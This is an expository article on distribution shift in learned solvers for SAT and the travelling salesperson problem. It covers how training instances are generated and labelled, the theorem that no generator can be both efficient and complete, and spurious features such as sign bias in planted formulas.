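# Distribution shift in learned solvers for hard combinatorial problems

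## Learned solvers and where their training instances come from

A combinatorial problem asks for a choice among a finite but usually enormous number of possibilities, such as the order in which a van should make its deliveries. A learned solver is a neural network trained to answer such problems, either from examples with known answers or through rewards for good answers. An instance is one specific case of a problem, such as a particular set of delivery addresses. Training takes thousands or millions of instances, which nearly always come from a generator (or sampler), a randomised procedure that outputs instances together with their correct answers, called labels. The choice of generator therefore determines what a network has the chance to learn. Distribution shift occurs when the instances a solver is used on follow a different distribution from its training instances. Most work on this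 shift concerns Boolean satisfiability and the travelling salesperson problem.

### The two problems and why they are hard

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) concerns formulas over variables that are either true (1) or false (0). A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a group of literals joined by "or". A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is a list of clauses joined by "and", so an assignment of truth values satisfies it when every clause contains at least one true literal. Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, give a two-clause example:

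(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

Setting x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1 makes both clauses true, so the formula is satisfiable. The formula (x₁) ∧ (¬x₁) is unsatisfiable, because either value of x₁ makes one of its clauses false. Any Boolean formula can be converted into a CNF formula that is satisfiable exactly when the original is, though the conversion may add variables. Engineers routinely translate questions about scheduling or chip correctness into CNF.

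In the travelling salesperson problem (TSP), an instance is a set of cities with a distance between each pair, and the task is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Even 20 cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. In the decision version, the task is to determine whether there is a tour no longer than a given length C.

Both yes-or-no questions belong to the class NP. A decision problem is in NP if every instance with the answer "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. For SAT the certificate is a satisfying assignment, and for the decision TSP it is a tour within the target cost. The class coNP is defined the same way, but with certificates for the answer "no". Nobody knows of a type of certificate that is short for every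 unsatisfiable formula, and most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. In practice, anyone can check a claimed satisfying assignment clause by clause, but checking a claim that none exists requires further evidence.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT and the decision TSP are both NP-complete. Whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time methods is the P versus NP question. It was still open in December 2026, when complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, restated a long-held belief that the answer is no. Fortnow adds that P and NP could differ while SAT solvers and neural networks still work well on the problems people care about. NP-hardness concerns the worst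 case, and classical SAT solvers already handle practical formulas with millions of variables. A learned solver can therefore be useful on NP-hard problems, but how useful it is depends on which instances it gets.

### How a graph neural network takes in a formula or a map

Most of the learned solvers discussed here are graph neural networks, which operate on nodes joined by edges and attach a list of numbers, called an embedding, to each node. In one round of message passing, every node receives numbers computed from its neighbours' embeddings, combines them (usually by adding them up) and updates its own embedding. The network uses the same small trained modules at every node, so a network trained on 40-variable formulas can also run on a formula with 400 variables, though this doesn't guarantee a good answer.

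*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduced NeuroSAT, the standard example for satisfiability. NeuroSAT turns a formula into a graph with one node per literal and one per clause. An edge links each literal to the clauses in which it occurs, and a second type of edge links each literal to its negation. The two-clause formula above becomes six literal nodes and two clause nodes, with four edges of the first type and three of the second. In each round, the clause nodes update from their literals, then the literal nodes update from their clauses and their negations. After 26 rounds, a small network converts each literal's embedding into a single number, its vote, and the average of the votes determines whether NeuroSAT classifies the formula as satisfiable. Renaming the variables or reordering the clauses cannot change the result, which is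 correct because neither affects satisfiability.

NeuroSAT was trained on formulas labeled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, without any satisfying assignments. On new 40-variable formulas from the same generator, it classified 85% correctly, with 96% accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas and 73% on satisfiable ones. Selsam and colleagues could also recover a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas by sorting the literal embeddings into two clusters. They concluded that the network searches for an assignment and switches its output to "satisfiable" only once it has found one. If that is right, an output of "unsatisfiable" mostly means that the network has not yet found an assignment.

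The travelling salesman problem (TSP) needs a slightly different graph, since the distances between cities carry most of the information. *Learning to Solve NP-Complete Problems* (Prates, Avelar and colleagues, 2018) presents a network for the decision TSP that gives embeddings to edges as well as cities. Each edge starts from two numbers, its length and the target route length C. Cities and edges exchange messages for 32 rounds, then the network computes a vote from each edge and averages the votes into a yes or no. On maps of 20 to 40 cities, with target lengths 2% above or below the optimum, the network reached 80% accuracy on instances not used in training.

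ConvTSP, introduced in *An Efficient Graph Convolutional Network Technique for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (Joshi, Laurent and Bresson, 2019), outputs a tour. Its 30-layer network takes in the cities' coordinates and the distances between them, and gives each edge a probability of being on the optimal tour. A search procedure then has to turn this "heat-map" into a valid tour, because keeping only the most likely edges would usually leave some cities with too many connections and others with too few. Beam search does this by starting at one city, extending many partial tours in parallel and keeping the 1,280 most probable at each step. One version of the method returns the shortest of the finished tours.

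Accuracy is the wrong measure for such a solver, because a tour can be slightly too long and still be useful. The usual measure is the optimality gap, the excess cost of the proposed solution divided by the optimum:

gap = (c(proposed) − c(optimal)) / c(optimal)

A tour of length 10.2 has a gap of 2% if the shortest possible tour has length 10. Joshi and colleagues trained a separate model for each map size and reported average gaps of 0.01% on maps of 50 cities and 1.39% on maps of 100. Those were the best results among learned solvers at the time, but classical solvers do better.

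### Labels, rewards and learned parts of classical solvers

All three networks were supervised, meaning they learned from labels. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) review 344 methods for TSP and related problems in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* and point out that a network that imitates an exact or expert solver is unlikely to outperform it. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a solver typically builds a tour one city at a time and receives a score at the end, such as the negative of the tour's length. It needs no solved examples and could in principle find strategies that no existing solver uses. However, the training signal is sparse, training uses a lot of memory and, in the comparison by Joshi and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed more training data than supervised learning.

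Learned SAT solvers can also train without labels. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) describes a network that proposes an assignment at every step, computes from the formula how far the assignment is from satisfying it, and uses the result to adjust the next proposal. A solver trained this way still depends on a generator for its training instances.

Learned solvers also differ in what happens when the network is wrong. NeuroSAT and the decision-TSP network are end-to-end solvers, so the network's output is the final answer. Other researchers place a network inside a classical solver. For SAT, this is usually a conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) solver, which assigns variables one after another and, when it reaches a contradiction, adds a clause that rules out the same dead end in future. Mojžíšek and colleagues cite NeuroCore, whose predictions guide the choice of the next variable,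 and NeuroComb, which identifies important variables and clauses. A CDCL solver is complete: given enough time, it either finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. Poor predictions on unfamiliar formulas therefore slow the solver down but leave its answer correct. In an end-to-end solver, distribution shift leads directly to wrong answers or needlessly long tours.

### Two ways to obtain a labelled instance

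Supervised training requires correct labels. Researchers can get them either by choosing an answer and building an instance around it, or by drawing a random instance and running an exact solver on it.

Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026), in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, take the first route. To make a satisfiable formula, their program draws a random assignment, the planted solution, and then writes clauses that it satisfies. Suppose the assignment is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1. For a first clause with exactly two true literals the program can choose x₁ and ¬x₂, which are true, and ¬x₃, which is false. A second clause with one true literal could be (x₂ ∨ x₃). The result,

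(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃),

is satisfiable without anyone having searched for a solution. For an unsatisfiable formula the program plants a contradiction instead. It takes a few variables and adds every possible combination of their signs as a clause. With two variables that gives (x₁ ∨ x₂), (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) and (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), and any assignment must violate one of the four. Further clauses can pad out the formula freely, since adding clauses never makes an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable.

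NeuroSAT's training data came from a generator that adds random clauses to a formula one at a time and calls the classical solver MiniSat after each, until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. Flipping the sign of one literal in the last clause makes the formula satisfiable again, because any assignment that satisfied the earlier clauses must have made every literal in the last one false. Each run yields a pair of formulas that differ in a single literal and have opposite labels. A formula with 40 variables has almost 200 clauses, so each pair needs almost 200 solver calls. The TSP networks relied on the classical solver Concorde for optimal tours. Joshi and colleagues used it to solve a million maps for each training set. Prates and colleagues got two labels from each solved map by asking whether a tour existed within a target length, set 2% above the optimum for a yes and 2% below it for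 a no.

The time solver calls take rises steeply with formula size. Gal and colleagues timed how long both routes took to produce one labelled pair, consisting of a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one. They ran CaDiCaL, a modern CDCL solver, on random formulas with three literals per clause and about 4.26 clauses per variable. Near that ratio, random formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable and are especially hard to solve.

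| Variables | With CaDiCaL (ms) | By construction (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.26 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 8.98 | 3.64 |
| 150 | 66.1 | 5.47 |
| 200 | 525 | 7.42 |
| 250 | 4,080 | 9.32 |

At 50 variables, producing a pair takes almost the same time with CaDiCaL as by construction. At 250, CaDiCaL takes 438 times as long. At those median speeds, one machine would need about 47 days to produce a million pairs with CaDiCaL and under three hours by construction. For 500 variables, Gal and colleagues extrapolate from the smaller sizes to a solver time of roughly 10⁸ milliseconds, more than a day per pair. These timings apply only to this hard family of random formulas, and CaDiCaL would solve many larger formulas from industry quickly. Anyone who labels with a solver therefore has an incentive to choose small or easy instances, which biases the training set towards them.

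*Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) describes a "Catch-22" in choosing between generators that are efficient but incomplete and generators that are complete but inefficient. An efficient generator runs in time polynomial in the size of the instance, and a complete one can output every instance of the problem with non-zero probability. Unless NP equals coNP, no generator that always labels correctly can be both. Instances built around a known answer may also contain patterns from their construction that reveal the label. Geisler and colleagues argue that labelling instances with a solver only partly avoids these problems, because the space of possible instances is so large that any sample small enough to be practical is extremely sparse, and a sparse enough sample is effectively equivalent to one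 from an efficient generator.

Gal and colleagues try to limit the effects of distribution shift by matching their formulas to a target benchmark. They copy the benchmark's clause lengths, how unevenly its variables occur, and how many literals per clause a typical assignment makes true. This is sensible if one has a benchmark that resembles the eventual use.

### What a score on generated instances leaves open

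Geisler and colleagues observe that the distribution a solver will face in practice is typically unknown and varies widely between applications, while researchers tend to draw training and test instances from the same generator. NeuroSAT's 85%, the decision-TSP network's 80% and ConvTSP's gap of 0.01% were all measured on test instances from the same generator as the training instances. These scores show that the networks did more than memorise their training sets, but they give little evidence of how the networks would perform on formulas from a chip designer or addresses from a courier.

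Ba and colleagues examined how much this matters for routing. They tested representative learned solvers on generalisation, without retraining them for the new instances, and many did worse than very simple rules such as nearest neighbour, which always travels to the closest unvisited city. They judged the field's conventional evaluation overly optimistic.

Instances met in use can differ from the training set in several ways, most obviously in size, with more variables or more cities. The decision-TSP network stayed above 80% accuracy within its training range of 20 to 40 cities, but its accuracy fell to chance as the number of cities grew beyond that range. Structure can also differ between instances of the same size. For example, a formula that encodes a graph-colouring problem has regularities that a random formula lacks. Selsam and colleagues tested NeuroSAT on several such encodings,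 with some success, but all of them came from small random graphs.

Hardness can also shift while the kind and size of map stay the same. When Prates and colleagues moved the target cost to within 1% of the optimum, accuracy fell from 80% to 66%; at 10% from the optimum, it rose to 100%. An accuracy figure for this network therefore means very little without the margin between the target and the optimum. In map problems, the coordinates can shift too. Both TSP networks trained on points scattered evenly over a square, whereas real addresses cluster in towns and along roads. Even shrinking a map is a shift, because it changes every coordinate and distance the network receives, although the best order of the cities stays the same.

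These shifts usually occur together. In the timings above, CaDiCaL's time per pair rose almost eightfold between 200 and 250 variables. A test set of larger random formulas is therefore also harder, so a drop in accuracy on it could be due to either the size or the difficulty.

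## Why fast generators of labelled instances produce an easier problem

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved that no generator for an NP-hard problem can be both efficient and complete, assuming that NP ≠ coNP. They also argued that the instances an efficient generator outputs form a sub-problem that is not NP-hard. Both results concern only the program that makes the data, so a better architecture or longer training cannot get around them.

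### What counts as a generator

Yehuda and colleagues call a generator a sampler and build it from two parts. A positive sampler is a randomised program that takes a length n and outputs an instance of that length whose answer is "yes", or reports that none exists. A negative sampler does the same for "no". The full sampler uses either part and returns an instance with its label. It is complete if it can produce every instance at or above some length.

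Labelling the instances is the difficult part. A simple program can produce random formulas in a fraction of a millisecond, but a sampler, as defined here, must also correctly label every formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

For SAT, planting a random solution is enough to give a complete positive sampler, one that can produce every satisfiable formula. Each such formula has at least one satisfying assignment, so the program has a nonzero chance of drawing one and then drawing exactly the formula's clauses.

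The negative half is the obstacle. The contradiction that Gal and colleagues plant, with a clause for every combination of signs, is only one of many. Consider

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃).

The first two clauses force x₁ to be true and the last two force it to be false, so this formula is unsatisfiable too. But no pair of variables occurs in all four combinations of signs, so the program can never output it. Another construction could cover this formula, but if NP ≠ coNP, no finite list of fast constructions can cover every unsatisfiable formula.

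### The random bits as a certificate

The proof rests on a simple observation. Apart from its coin flips, a generator is an ordinary deterministic program. If someone writes down the flips as a string z of zeros and ones, anybody else can rerun the program on z and get the same instance with the same label. A program that runs in polynomial time can flip only polynomially many coins, so z is short. It therefore works as a certificate for the instance w:

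1. Run the generator, reading the next bit of z wherever it would flip a coin.
2. Check that the output is w.
3. Accept the label that comes with it.

This works for both "yes" and "no" instances. Classifying the generator's outputs therefore has short certificates for both answers, which places the problem in NP ∩ coNP. Someone who sees only w may be unable to find z, but a certificate only has to exist. This is new only for unsatisfiable formulas, which in general have no known short certificates.

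Suppose the sub-problem were still NP-hard. Then some polynomial-time translation f would turn any formula φ into an instance f(φ) that has the same answer and that the generator can output. If φ is unsatisfiable, some string z makes the generator output f(φ) with the label "no". Given z, a checker could compute f(φ), run the generator on z and confirm that it outputs f(φ) with that label. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short certificate, so NP would equal coNP.

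Incompleteness follows by a similar argument. If an efficient generator could output every formula with its correct label, then every unsatisfiable formula could be certified by the string z that generates it, and NP would again equal coNP. Yehuda and colleagues first derive this for NP-complete problems from a 1990 result by Sanchis on generating test cases, then extend it to all NP-hard problems.

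A generator can make a problem easier by leaving out the hard instances. Deciding whether a graph contains k nodes that are all joined to one another, known as the clique problem, is NP-complete. Yehuda and colleagues imagine a generator that outputs only planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without crossing edges. Every label would be correct, but the clique problem on planar graphs can be solved in polynomial time, so a network could master this data and be no closer to solving the general problem.

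### Altered copies of solved instances

Data augmentation is a common way to get more labelled instances from a slow solver. Researchers label a small seed set with an exact solver and then alter each seed in ways that preserve its answer. The whole process is not an efficient generator, since the solver may have taken exponential time on the seeds, but Yehuda and colleagues argue that it still produces an easier problem.

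Once the seed instances exist, a program can store them in a table with their labels. It can then generate new instances quickly by picking a seed and applying random alterations. The seed's position in the table and the random choices of alterations together certify the new instance's label. Augmentation can multiply the number of instances a hundredfold, but it produces only instances whose answers follow quickly from a seed. The same limit applies to test instances that researchers make by perturbing solved ones.

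If longer instances require new seeds, the table has to grow with instance length, and the argument then needs a somewhat stronger assumption than NP ≠ coNP. Most complexity theorists also accept that assumption.

### A problem whose first bit gives the answer away

NP ∩ coNP is only an upper limit on the difficulty of the sub-problem. Yehuda and colleagues describe an artificial case to show how far below this limit a sub-problem can fall. They start with a set L₁ of bit strings. They assume that deciding whether a string belongs to L₁ is NP-hard and that efficient programs almost never output a long string that does. They then put one extra bit in front of each string and define the answers as follows.

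| First bit | Rest belongs to L₁ | Rest does not belong to L₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | no | yes |

An efficient generator almost always produces instances from the right-hand column, where a first bit of 1 means "yes" and a 0 means "no". A network trained on such data could score almost perfectly by reading only that bit. It would then be wrong on every instance in the left-hand column, which contains the hard instances.

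The published proof has a gap. The appendix constructs L₁ from strings that fast programs rarely produce, but it never shows that L₁ is NP-hard. The two properties are hard to reconcile. If L₁ were NP-hard through an ordinary translation from SAT that does not shrink its input, a program could write down a formula with a known solution, translate it, and output a member of L₁ every time. The construction is a useful illustration of complete leakage, but I would not count it as an established theorem. The certificate argument does not depend on it.

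*Roughly Polynomial Time* (2016) gives a sounder example, which applies to every problem whose instances can carry extra information without changing the answer. This includes SAT and all other known natural NP-complete problems. The generator draws a random string of digits and, if necessary, changes one digit so that the sum is odd for a "yes" and even for a "no". It then uses a reversible polynomial-time translation to turn the string into an instance with that answer. Anyone who knows the translation can reverse it and read the label from whether the sum is odd or even. The generator has exponentially many possible outputs, but the problem restricted to these outputs is solvable in polynomial time. It is unclear whether a network would discover a clue this well hidden.

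### The query-containment experiment

Yehuda and colleagues tested augmentation on conjunctive query containment, an NP-complete problem from database theory. A conjunctive query retrieves everything in a database that meets a list of conditions joined by "and". Query p is contained in query q if, in any database, every result of p is also a result of q. For example, a query for the table rows whose first two entries are equal is contained in a query for all the rows.

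The seeds were pairs (p, q) drawn from a distribution in which p was contained in q about half the time. Contained and non-contained pairs came from the same procedure and had the same structure, so surface features alone should have been of little help in telling them apart. The theorem prover Vampire labelled the seeds. A program then extended each seed into a chain of 99 further pairs, applying up to three answer-preserving rewrites at each step. One rewrite merges two variables in p, which makes p more restrictive, so if p was contained in q before, it still is.

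The network used long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which process a sequence one token at a time while updating an internal memory. One pair of layers processed p and another processed q, and the network turned the difference between their final states into a probability of containment. After training on 15 million pairs, five copies of the network averaged 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 test pairs produced from new seeds with the same augmentation. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, performed about as well.

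Yehuda and colleagues were suspicious that such a simple network did so well, so they made two more test sets and labelled them with an exact solver. The first held all 537,477,120 pairs in which each query has two conditions. Accuracy was lower on this set, even though always answering "no" would score above 90%. The second held 250,000 pairs from the balanced seed distribution, with ten conditions in p and eight in q. Accuracy was lower still, although the balance of answers matched the training data.

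They concluded that the network had learned to exploit some property of the generation method. They did not identify the property, but their list of rewrites suggests it may be the relative lengths of the two queries. For contained pairs, the rewrites add conditions to p and delete them from q. For the other pairs, the rewrites add conditions to q. After many rewrites, the relative lengths could reveal much of the answer, even if the seeds showed no such difference.

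The experiment can't fully separate this from other causes. The ten-and-eight pairs are at the top of the size range, so size may explain part of the drop, and the two-condition pairs have a very different balance of answers. Yehuda and colleagues don't report a cleaner test, which would have used fresh pairs from the seed distribution, with the training set's mix of sizes and no rewrites. Their results do show that 94.2% was a poor guide to accuracy on the wider problem.

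### Hard problems that are not NP-hard

A problem that is not NP-hard may still be hard. NP ∩ coNP contains problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm on ordinary computers, such as deciding whether a whole number N has a prime factor smaller than k. The list of N's prime factors certifies either answer. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so 91 has a prime factor below 10 but none below 5. Checking such a list is fast, but widely used encryption relies on the difficulty of finding it for numbers with many hundreds of digits.

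A generator can be efficient and still produce instances that are hard to learn from. The program picks two large primes, multiplies them, chooses a number k, and encodes as a SAT formula the question of whether the product has a prime factor smaller than k. It can label the formula easily because it chose the primes. A network that did well on these formulas without relying on some accidental clue would have learned to break codes that depend on factoring being hard.

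Planted formulas can also be hard. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) includes among its planted models a proposed one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also describes how to make planted formulas harder by adjusting how many literals per clause the planted assignment makes true. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) continues work on "quiet" planting, which aims to hide the solution by making planted formulas resemble ordinary random ones. It gives theoretical hardness results for formulas with more than two planted solutions in any arrangement. Planting a solution produces only satisfiable formulas, so a labelled training set would still need a source of unsatisfiable ones.

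NP-hardness also describes the worst case, whereas a network's accuracy is an average over the instances a generator tends to output. Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey *Average-Case Complexity* raises the possibility that no efficient algorithm solves every SAT formula, but that for every sampler of supposedly hard formulas, some efficient algorithm solves most of its output. The theorem therefore can't predict whether a particular generator's instances will be trivial for a network or as hard as code-breaking. Gal and colleagues' formulas are close to trivial in principle, because a program can classify all of them by looking for the block of clauses with every combination of signs.

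### Which kind of reduction the result covers

The claim that the sub-problem is not NP-hard needs a technical qualification, because the sub-problem is not an ordinary decision problem. A solver for an ordinary decision problem has to be right on every input, but here it only has to be right on instances the generator can output, and there may be no fast way to recognise those. *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (Even, Selman and Yacobi, 1984) calls this a promise problem. The solver may assume that its input satisfies some condition, the promise, and may answer anything if it does not.

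For promise problems, short certificates on both sides do not always rule out NP-hardness. Even and colleagues give a counterexample. The input is a pair of formulas, the promise is that exactly one is satisfiable, and the question is whether it is the first. A satisfying assignment for the first formula certifies "yes", and one for the second certifies "no". Yet a program that can call a solver for this problem can also solve SAT:

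1. Take any formula and make two versions, one with x₁ set to 0 and one with x₁ set to 1.
2. Ask the solver which version is satisfiable, and keep that one.
3. Repeat for each remaining variable, then check whether the resulting assignment satisfies the original formula.

If both versions are satisfiable at some step, the promise is broken, but either choice works. If neither is satisfiable, no choice can lead to a satisfying assignment, so the final check correctly fails.

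This procedure is a Cook reduction, which may call the solver many times and use the answers in any way. The proof that the generator's sub-problem is not NP-hard used a Karp reduction, which translates the input once and returns the solver's answer unchanged. Goldreich (2005), in *On Promise Problems*, traces the difference to calls that break the promise. If every call satisfies the promise, each answer can be given a certificate, and together these certify the whole computation. The answer to a call that breaks the promise may have no certificate. Goldreich therefore singles out "smart" reductions, which never make such calls, so the original argument applies to them.

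A generator's promise is easier to certify than the counterexample's. The string z certifies that the generator can output the instance, whereas certifying that exactly one of two formulas is satisfiable would require a proof that one of them is unsatisfiable. Even and colleagues conjectured that a problem with certificates for both answers and for the promise itself is never NP-hard, even under Cook reductions.

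*Disjoint NP-Pairs* (Glaßer, Selman and colleagues, 2003) studies this situation through pairs of non-overlapping sets in NP, like a generator's "yes" and "no" outputs. It proves that the Karp version of the conjecture is equivalent to NP ≠ coNP. The Cook version is at least as strong and may be strictly stronger. The paper points to an oracle, an imaginary source of answers that every program can consult, relative to which NP ≠ coNP but the Cook version fails. Proof techniques that still work with any oracle therefore can't derive the Cook version from NP ≠ coNP alone.

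The result of Yehuda and colleagues thus holds for Karp and smart reductions if NP ≠ coNP, and for Cook reductions if the 1984 conjecture is true, as Glaßer and colleagues believe. The impossibility of an efficient and complete generator needs no such qualification. If a generator could output every instance, the promise would exclude no instances, and the sub-problem would be an ordinary decision problem.

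### Training data outside the theorem

The theorem applies only to generators whose labels are always correct, and allowing even a tiny error rate is enough to avoid its conclusion. Take random formulas with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses of three literals each. A given assignment satisfies all the clauses with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, so the chance that a formula is satisfiable is below 10⁻²⁷. A program that generates such formulas and labels them all "unsatisfiable" is fast, can output every unsatisfiable formula of this form, and is almost never wrong. Adding a planted sampler covers the satisfiable ones. The combined generator still does little for training, since the planted formulas may contain clues to their labels.

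Reinforcement learning needs no labels, so Yehuda and colleagues exempt it from their argument. A program that scatters cities at random can produce any map, and computing the length of a proposed tour is easy. However, measuring the optimality gap still requires optimal tours, so testing remains difficult. Another way to avoid the need for exact labels in training is to use approximate solutions. *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trains a graph neural network on the intermediate steps of a polynomial-time approximation algorithm. These steps are quick to compute at any size, and the resulting network generalised well to a benchmark of hard instances of minimum vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest nodes that touch every edge of a graph.

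The theorem also does not cover training sets labelled by an exact solver, because it is about how running time grows with size, and a solver may be fast enough at any fixed size. At the speed Gal and colleagues measured for 50-variable formulas, CaDiCaL would label a million pairs in under 40 minutes. A generator that uses a solver can still be incomplete. For example, NeuroSAT's generator stops at the first clause that makes a formula unsatisfiable, so it never outputs an unsatisfiable formula that would stay unsatisfiable without its last clause.

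Geisler and colleagues do not prove that the theorem's conclusions extend to sparse solver-labelled samples. Their argument that an efficient generator could have produced the same data is weak as it stands, because such a generator could produce any finite set of labelled instances by storing them in a table. That is true even of a perfectly representative sample, so it doesn't show that a sample is biased or easy.

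Sparse sampling alone also does not prevent learning. Networks learn to recognise objects from a tiny share of all possible images. The sample needs to represent the instances the network will be used on, and a random solver-labelled sample does represent the distribution it came from. Yehuda and colleagues limit their conclusion to methods that need dense sampling. They allow that a model able to learn from sparse data could train on a small solver-labelled set, but conjecture that such a model would have to contain some kind of exact solver.

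A weaker version of the claim is reasonable. The fewer instances a network trains on, the more rules fit all of them, including rules that fail on other instances. A small solver-labelled sample can therefore let the network learn spurious features, but whether it does has to be checked for each generator.

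## Features that predict the answer without solving the instance

A spurious feature predicts the label under one distribution of instances but does not determine it in general. The first bit in the artificial language of Yehuda and colleagues is an extreme case, since it predicts the label of almost every instance that a fast generator can produce. Most spurious features are weaker and come from ordinary choices about how to build a dataset.

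### A definition through conditional probability

Let X be anything a program can compute from an instance, such as the number of clauses in a formula. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, look at the probability

Pr(label = 1 | X = x),

which is the share of "yes" instances among those where the feature has the value x. If a dataset has equally many instances of each label, an uninformative feature gives 0.5 for every x. The further the probability moves from 0.5, the more the feature reveals. A classifier that sees only X can reach an accuracy of

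Σₓ Pr(X = x) · max(Pr(label = 1 | X = x), Pr(label = 0 | X = x)).

Suppose a feature takes two values equally often, and the answer is "yes" for 90% of instances with the first value and 10% of instances with the second. Guessing from this feature alone then gives 90% accuracy. These percentages depend on the instance generator as well as on the problem. If another generator reverses them, the same guesses are right 10% of the time, even though every label from both generators is correct.

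Training only lowers a network's loss on the training distribution. If a spurious feature lowers this loss as much as a real algorithm would and is easier to compute, nothing in the objective favours the algorithm.

### How a planted solution shows through

The best-studied example comes from planted 3-SAT formulas, in which every clause has three literals. Once a program has picked three variables for a clause, it can give them signs in eight ways. The planted assignment rules out the one that makes all three literals false. Of the remaining seven, three have one true literal, three have two and one has three, for a total of 12 true literals out of 21. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005) point out in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* that if the program chooses uniformly among these seven, each literal agrees with the planted assignment with probability 4/7.

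A solver can exploit this by giving each variable the value that makes most of its literals true. Near 4.26 clauses per variable, a variable occurs about 13 times, and this majority vote is right about 70% of the time. With 301 occurrences, it is right more than 99% of the time. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* describes these simple planted formulas as solvable in linear time by such a vote, but at 13 occurrences the vote alone would get many variables wrong.

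The bias also appears without planting. *On the random satisfiable process* (2008) analyses formulas built by going through random clauses and keeping each one that leaves the formula satisfiable. When such a formula is dense enough, every satisfying assignment almost certainly agrees with the majority vote on all but a tiny fraction of the variables.

Sign counts can also reveal the label when the satisfiable half of a training set is planted and the unsatisfiable half consists of random formulas with evenly chosen signs. At 4.26 clauses per variable, the squared difference between a variable's positive and negative occurrence counts averages about 12.8 in the random formulas and 16.1 in the planted ones. The gap between these averages is about twice the sampling error with 200 variables and about five times with 1,000. A graph neural network already adds up messages from each variable's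 clauses, so it could compute a similar statistic and classify most of these formulas without looking for a solution.

Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, measured how much planting helps classical solvers. On formulas with at least 1,000 variables and 20 to 60 clauses per variable, the solver zChaff made 100 to 100,000 times fewer branching decisions with one planted assignment than with none. Another solver, Satz, gained almost nothing. Satz always tries "false" first for a variable, so it never uses the majority sign.

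One remedy is to plant two solutions, an assignment and its complement, which gives every variable the opposite value. This rules out two of the eight sign patterns a three-literal clause can have. In the remaining six, 9 of the 18 literals are true, so a literal's sign no longer hints at its variable's planted value. Below the density at which random formulas become unsatisfiable, the local search solver WalkSAT took as long on these formulas as on random ones. Jia and colleagues instead planted one assignment and chose each clause it satisfies with probability proportional to qᵗ, where t is the number of true literals in the clause. At q ≈ 0.618 the signs balance. WalkSAT's running time on these formulas grew exponentially with the number of variables, while on formulas with two complementary solutions it grew only polynomially.

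Balancing single literals still leaves a clue in pairs of literals. In a random clause, two literals have the same truth value under a given assignment half the time. The share falls to a third with complementary planted solutions and to 38% with q ≈ 0.618. A generator can balance the pairs too by allowing only the four sign patterns with an odd number of true literals. But every clause then corresponds to a parity equation, and anyone who knows this can find the solution by Gaussian elimination. *Quiet Planting* acknowledges that its formulas have this weakness and suggests adding a little noise.

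### A contradiction that always looks the same

Gal and colleagues' program chooses unevenly among the seven patterns so that the number of true literals per clause matches the target benchmark. It does this for unsatisfiable formulas too, building most of their clauses around a reference assignment that satisfies those clauses. The contradiction comes only from the added block, which contains every sign pattern of a few variables. The reference assignment violates exactly one clause in the block, so deleting that clause would make the whole formula satisfiable.

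Because both kinds of formula are built around an assignment, sign counts should be less predictive of the label, but the presence or absence of a block still predicts it perfectly. The rule "unsatisfiable if there is a block, satisfiable otherwise" would fail on ordinary random 3-SAT, where a block consists of eight clauses on the same three variables. A random formula with 100 variables and 426 clauses has, on average, less than one pair of clauses on the same three variables, so a block is extremely unlikely. The rule would therefore label nearly every formula satisfiable and score about 50% on a balanced test set.

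An experiment by Selsam and colleagues suggests that a graph neural network can learn this kind of rule. They trained the NeuroSAT architecture on formulas in which every unsatisfiable example contained one of three small contradictions, each three to nine clauses long. Each satisfiable example contained a near copy of the contradiction with one literal flipped. The trained network, NeuroUNSAT, reached 100% accuracy on test formulas from the same generator, while NeuroSAT reached 85% on its own data. NeuroUNSAT seemed to work by recognising the three contradictions. Selsam and colleagues did not expect it to work on other contradictions and found no evidence that it had learned a general way to prove unsatisfiability.

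Gal and colleagues tested their networks on G4SATBench, an existing benchmark whose formulas do not contain planted blocks, which makes their results more informative than scores on formulas from their own generator. After training on 10,000 generated formulas, their main network correctly classified 64.0% of the easy 3-SAT test set. Half of the set's 200 formulas are satisfiable, so 64% is about four standard errors above chance, and the network must have learned something besides the block. It also had to predict an assignment during training, which may have helped. A version without the paper's architectural addition scored 60.5%, only seven fewer formulas.

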